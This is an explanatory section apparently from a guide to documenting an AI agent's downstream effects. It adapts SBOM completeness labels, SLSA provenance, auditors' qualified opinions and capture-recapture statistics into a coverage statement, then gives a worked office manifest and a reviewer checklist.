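The firm's notice to its customer has a row for what the firm doesn't know. A manifest needs a longer version of that row, a *coverage statement*, which lists where the author looked and which *blind spots* remain. A blind spot is a class of effects that the author has no means of observing. Software makers and auditors have written such statements for years, and a manifest's author can use theirs as models.

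### Unknown or withheld

A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, lists a program's components, including the components inside other components. When someone discovers a flaw in a common component, a firm can search its SBOMs for the programs that contain that component, but the search will miss any program whose SBOM omits it.

NTIA's 2021 US guidance, *The Minimum Elements*, included "Known Unknowns" among its recommended practices. According to nd-crane's *Minimum SBOM Elements*, an SBOM author who couldn't list every dependency had to identify the gaps explicitly. On 29 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced that guidance with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Organisations had found "Known Unknowns" ambiguous, so the SBOM author should now state whether they don't know a missing item or are withholding it.

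The difference between what the author left out and what nobody knows matters in a manifest because the reader needs to know whom to ask. If the author leaves out the names of the 40 deleted files because one of them is "Dismissal letter, A. Khan", the manager can ask the author for them. If nobody knows whether the client forwarded her copy, asking the author won't help.

CISA also wants readers to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't on the list. This closed-world assumption is a reasonable goal for a program because someone can scan the finished files for components the list omits. But nobody at the firm can scan the wholesaler's order book, so a manifest's author should promise completeness only for systems they have fully checked.

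### One label for each part

CycloneDX is a widely used SBOM format. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* defines ten labels for how complete a part of an SBOM is. Six are narrower versions of "incomplete", such as one for lists that cover only the author's own components. The other four are below, with examples from the office task.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
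| Complete | No further items are known to exist | Changes the agent made to the firm's calendar |
| Incomplete | Further items exist | Guests by name, when the list shows a group of 40 as one address |
| Unknown | The list may or may not be complete | Copies of the deleted files |
| Not specified | The author hasn't stated anything; this is the default | Any manifest without a coverage statement |

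A "complete" label means only that no further items are *known*. It also applies only to the part it names, not to the parts inside it. The worked example in CycloneDX's *Component Compositions* shows how easy this is to miss. In it, an application depends on libraries A and B, and B depends on C. The accompanying text describes the dependency relationships as complete, but the label in the sample file names only the application. Under the standard, that label covers only the application's own dependencies, A and B, so B could still have dependencies besides C.

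The standard also says that a component without dependencies should have an empty entry, and that software reading the list shouldn't treat a missing entry as proof that there are none. Nian and colleagues found the same difficulty in agents' logs. Their measure of how much of a run a log covers can't by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest marking the start and end of each phase. In a manifest, the equivalent is to write "Triggers on this calendar: checked on 2 March, none found" instead of leaving the line out.

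### Why SLSA dropped its completeness boxes

SLSA, a framework for making software harder to tamper with, uses *provenance*, a record of how a program was built and from what. Version 0.2 of the provenance format included three true-or-false completeness fields, one each for the build's parameters, environment and materials. Google Cloud's documentation describes these fields as what the builder *claims* to be complete.

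SLSA removed the fields in a release candidate for version 1.0, as part of a revision meant to reduce misinterpretation. Readers now have to infer completeness from the identity of the build platform. SLSA gives no separate reason for dropping the fields, but one clear problem is that "true" doesn't explain how the builder would know, so a careless builder and a careful one could both write it. At Build Level 3, the new version instead requires the record to include every parameter an outsider can control, but only a best effort at listing dependencies.

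A manifest shouldn't have a "complete: yes" box either. It should describe the mechanism that makes a claim believable, such as "The agent can reach the calendar only through software that logs each call before sending it." SLSA can leave the mechanism implicit because its readers decide in advance which platforms they trust. The manager has probably never heard of the logging software, so the author has to explain what it does.

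### The auditor's "except for"

The international standard ISA 705 sets out what auditors do when they can't get enough evidence. If undetected errors could be important but would affect only part of the accounts, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, which approves the accounts "except for" the possible effects of the gap. One of the standard's examples is a company with a stake in a foreign business whose finances the auditor couldn't examine. If undetected errors could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a *disclaimer of opinion*, which declines to give any opinion on the accounts. In both cases the report must explain what evidence was missing.

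A manifest's author can also ask how far a gap spreads. If the helpdesk's log for 2 March is missing, only the line about the ticket is in doubt, and the author can claim coverage except for the ticket's automations. If the agent could have bypassed its own log, any number of calls to any system could be missing from it, so the author should make no claim about coverage. The manager can still use the individual lines, because the calendar event is on Thursday whatever else the agent did.

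### A status for every line

| Status | What the author has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Read the result in a system the firm controls | The event is now on Thursday |
| Confirmed by another party | Somebody else's record or statement | The shop's order page shows a refund |
| Inferred | Evidence of something else that makes the effect likely | The backup expired on 1 April, because the firm keeps each one for 30 days |
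| Unknown | No good evidence either way | The shop may have reordered stock |

The status describes where the information came from, not how likely it is to be true. The inference about the backup is nearly certain, while "Client reports deleting her copy" has confirmation from another party but could still be wrong, because she may have forgotten an attachment. Each status needs a source and a date so that the reader can judge how strong the evidence is.

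A single line often combines several claims. "Closing the ticket caused a €90 invoice" contains two observed events, the ticket closure and the invoice, and an inferred causal link between them. The author should give the causal link its own line, because it is the part most likely to be wrong.

Logs can make a fact look better supported than it is. Nian and colleagues distinguish between the share of actions that appear in a log and the share of each action's details that the log keeps. In their example, a log records a database call but not the query or the answer. Someone writing the statement from such a log can mark "Queried the customer database" as observed, but can't tell from it which customers the agent looked up.

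"Unknown" should come with a reason, so that the manager can judge whether more work would help. A phone call can resolve "shop not asked", but "log has no approval field" can't be fixed for this task, although the firm can add the field before the next one. The author must also avoid reporting "not found" as "doesn't exist". For the 55 tools for which they had no comparable hints, for example, Waghmare and Sufi state that they couldn't verify any hints in their sources, not that the tools have none.

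### The parts of a coverage statement

A list of effects can be complete only for a given boundary, set of effect types and closing time, so the statement has to give all three. It also has to name the blind spots and give readers a way to report an omission.

- *Systems read.* Name each system and the date the author read it. SBOMs now also state whether their data comes from before, during or after the build. A manifest needs this too, since a list of collaborators saved before the deletion may be better than one reconstructed afterwards.
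- *Effect types.* List what the author looked for, such as messages, payments and changes to access. A reader can then see that nobody looked for, say, changes to advertising profiles.
- *Closing time.* Give the date and hour when the search ended, and mark any line that the author updated later.
- *Blind spots.* Name the system or group of people, and state what might have happened there.
- *How to report an omission.* Give a named person and a reference number. CISA expects SBOM authors to correct errors promptly and issue a new version when they do, and a manifest's author should do the same.

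The statement should also name its author, so that the manager knows whether an agent wrote the manifest of its own work. Software bills of materials (SBOMs) have separate fields for who made the software and who wrote the list.

Precise limits also keep readers from taking ordinary words to mean more than was checked. When Waghmare and Sufi tested whether recovery commands restored a code project exactly, they first listed what they would compare. The list included the files' contents and any unfinished merge but left out some internal history and timestamps, so "exact" had a definite meaning. A statement such as "folder restored" should likewise specify what was checked, because the files may be back while the client's link is still broken.

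### Estimating what both lists missed

Suppose two people each list the effects of the same task. One starts from the agent's log and finds 18. The other starts from inboxes, accounts and phone calls and finds 15, of which 12 are also on the first list. Together they have found 18 + 15 − 12 = 21 effects.

The overlap gives a clue to how many they both missed. The first person found 12 of the 15 effects on the second list, or 80%. If that person also found 80% of all the effects, their 18 must be 80% of the total, *N*:

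N = 18/0.8 = (18 × 15)/12 = 22.5

This suggests that one or two effects are on neither list. With lists this short, chance alone could put the number missed anywhere from none to about four. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

The method assumes that the two lists are independent. If both people relied on the helpdesk's ticket history, they would tend to find the same effects and miss the same ones, making the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Independent lists of the same lengths might have shared only nine effects, which would have given an estimate of 30. The estimate is too high if each person searches where the other can't. OpenAI's private logs and the outside investigators' public web pages probably revealed different kinds of incident, so a small overlap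 between them would lead to an overestimate of how many both had missed.

Both people must also use the same boundary and closing time, list only real effects, and recognise when two entries describe the same effect. If one writes "customer billed" and the other writes "invoice 90 EUR" for the same bill, counting them as two effects would inflate the estimate.

### What a clean audit proves

A firm can also estimate how often its manifests leave something out. Suppose an auditor rechecks 60 of the agent's tasks, chosen at random, and finds no omission in any manifest. The true share of manifests with an omission, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of 60 clean results is:

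(1 − p)⁶⁰

If *p* is 5%, the chance of 60 clean results is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So a firm with faulty manifests for one in 20 tasks would pass the audit about once in 22 attempts. The *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3/*n* after *n* clean results. Here that is 3/60, or 5%, so an agent that does 1,000 tasks a year could have omissions in up to 50 manifests. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 clean results.

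The rule assumes that the sample is random, that one task's result doesn't affect another's, and that the agent and its tools stay the same. The old result is a poor guide after a switch to a new helpdesk with new triggers. The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every faulty manifest. If they would notice only half, the limit doubles to 10%.

Neither estimate covers effects that no available method could detect. Suppose the task also had 100 effects at the wholesaler that neither list-maker could see. Their lists would still contain 18 and 15 effects with 12 in common, so the estimate would still be 22.5. An auditor with the same access as the manifest's author would also miss all 100 and pass the manifest. The coverage statement could therefore read, "We estimate that one or two further effects exist, of kinds we can detect." Without "of kinds we can detect", the manager would think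 the estimate covered everything the agent caused.

### Would anybody read it?

A manager who gets 20 manifests a week, each ending with "Some downstream effects may not have been recorded", will soon stop reading that sentence. Caveats like this can also protect the author more than they help the reader. Both objections apply to that sentence because it would be true of any task, so the manager learns nothing from it about this one.

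Repetition dulls attention. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. The visual response dropped sharply by the second viewing, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. A caveat that changes with the facts might hold readers' attention in the same way, though the experiment changed only how the warnings looked.

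Company reports provide more direct evidence about specific wording. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu measured how often the risk warnings in US annual reports contained details such as names, places, dates and amounts. The stock market reacted more strongly to reports with more specific warnings, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks. Companies choose how specific to be, so the wording may not have caused these differences. Investors also have money at stake and may read more closely than a busy manager.

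Admitting gaps probably won't make the whole manifest look unreliable. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Some participants saw a number with a range, and others saw a vague statement that it could be higher or lower. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when the wording was vague, so "up to 51 people" is probably a safer phrase than "possibly more people".

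| Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|
| Some downstream effects may not have been recorded | Closing the ticket started a workflow we haven't checked. Ask the bookkeeper whether it issued an invoice. |
| Copies may persist | Two colleagues have all 40 files on their laptops |
| Some recipients may not have seen the notice | We can't tell whether the 40 group members saw the new date. Ask the group's organiser to remind them before Tuesday. |

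If the first specific warning had been in the manifest on 2 March, the firm could have found the €90 invoice that day instead of ten weeks later.

Specific warnings take longer to write, and a manager who sees three named gaps may assume that there are no others. One fixed sentence, "We did not look for effects of any other kind", is enough to prevent that. None of these studies tested manifests, but a firm can easily test one by asking a few managers which gaps they remember a day after reading it.

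### The finished manifest

The author closed this manifest on 30 April and updated line 2 after the customer complained on 12 May. Suppose that by then the manager had accepted the €15 return fee and cancelled the delivery trial in time, and that the firm had sent the client her missing file from the backup.

**For the manager to decide:** renew or delete the weekly report by 31 August.

| Line | What changed | Status and source |
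|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client meeting moved from Tuesday 3 March to Thursday 5 March | Observed: calendar, 2 March |
| 1 | Agent asked Google to email all guests: 12 addresses, one of them a group of 40, so up to 51 people before forwarding | Observed: agent's log and guest list, 2 March |
| 1 | One group member came on Tuesday | Confirmed: manager, 3 March |
| 1 | One guest paid €40 to change her train and will give her firm's spring order to a supplier she met on the free Tuesday (her choices) | Confirmed: her reply, 4 March |
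| 2 | Support ticket closed before anyone had fixed the problem; helpdesk emailed the customer and called a workflow service | Observed: ticket history, 2 March |
| 2 | Customer received a €90 invoice; firm cancelled it and reopened the ticket | Observed: accounts and helpdesk, 13 May |
| 2 | The closed ticket caused the invoice | Inferred: same ticket, one minute apart; webhook log expired on 1 April |
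| 3 | Projector and mount bought and returned: charged €300 and €180, refunded €465, net cost €15 | Confirmed: card statement and shop's order page, 21 March |
| 3 | Order started a delivery trial; manager cancelled it before the first €9 charge | Confirmed: shop's email, 30 March |
| 3 | Shop may have reordered stock | Unknown: shop not asked |
| 4 | 40 files permanently deleted from the firm's drive | Observed: drive, 2 March |
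| 4 | Client's link stopped working, and she spent an afternoon on an old version; firm sent her the current one | Confirmed: client, 10 March |
| 4 | Two colleagues had copies of all 40 files on their laptops | Confirmed: both colleagues, 3 March |
| 4 | Firm's last backup of the files expired on 1 April | Inferred: 30-day retention setting |
| 5 | Weekly report sent eight times to 12 people, 96 emails in all; next run 4 May, under the manager's account | Observed: sent mail and scheduler, 30 April |
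| 5 | Outside consultant received all eight reports; manager removed her when her contract ended | Observed: recipient list, 30 April |

The coverage statement follows on the same page.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Author and version | Office administrator, working from the agent's log; version 2, 13 May 2026 |
| Systems read | Agent's log, calendar, helpdesk, accounts, drive, sent mail, scheduler, card statement and shop's order page, on the dates shown |
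| Strongest claim | Complete for calls the agent issued, because its software logs each call before sending it and the agent has no other route |
| Effect types | Messages, payments, deletions, changes to access and scheduled jobs, plus any reactions people reported |
| Closing time | 17:00 on 30 April 2026, except line 2, updated 13 May |
| Blind spots | The customer's own automations; the shop's stock and wholesale orders; forwarded invitations and files; what people concluded but didn't tell us |
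| Withheld | Names of the deleted files; the manager can ask the author |
| Other kinds of effect | We did not look for them |
| To report an omission | Call the office administrator and quote M-0302; we reply within two working days |

### What a reviewer should look for

This manifest still has a fault. The workflow that issued the invoice also posted "ticket closed" in the sales team's chat, and the chat is neither among the systems read nor among the blind spots. The author could have read it but didn't think to. A reviewer can catch this kind of omission by comparing the coverage statement with a list of every system the firm uses. Other faults to look for are:

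- *A success message standing in for an effect on people.* "Guests notified" isn't justified by a successful call to Google.
- *One status for several facts.* If the author had marked the whole invoice story "observed", nobody would question whether the closed ticket caused it.
- *"None" where nobody looked.* Ask for the date and the account the author used for the search.
- *A final state that hides earlier ones.* "No projector" would be true on 21 March, but it would leave three card entries unexplained.
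- *A count of the wrong thing.* Twelve addresses are not twelve people, and one schedule is not one email.
- *A continuing job without an owner or an end date.* Somebody has to be responsible for the report after the manifest closes.
- *A caveat that would fit any task.* Replace it with the name of a system or person, or delete it.
- *"Unknown" used for something the author is withholding, or could learn from one phone call.* The shop's stock order on line 3 is a mild case, since somebody could ring the shop.
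- *An estimate without its assumptions.* "About 22 effects in total" needs to state who made the two lists and which effects neither could have found.
- *A contact nobody answers.* The reviewer should call the number.

The reviewer should also check accuracy by picking a few lines and trying to reproduce them from the named sources. Then they should search for effects without looking at the manifest and check whether it lists what they find. This search produces an independent list, which the firm can use to estimate how many effects both searches missed.
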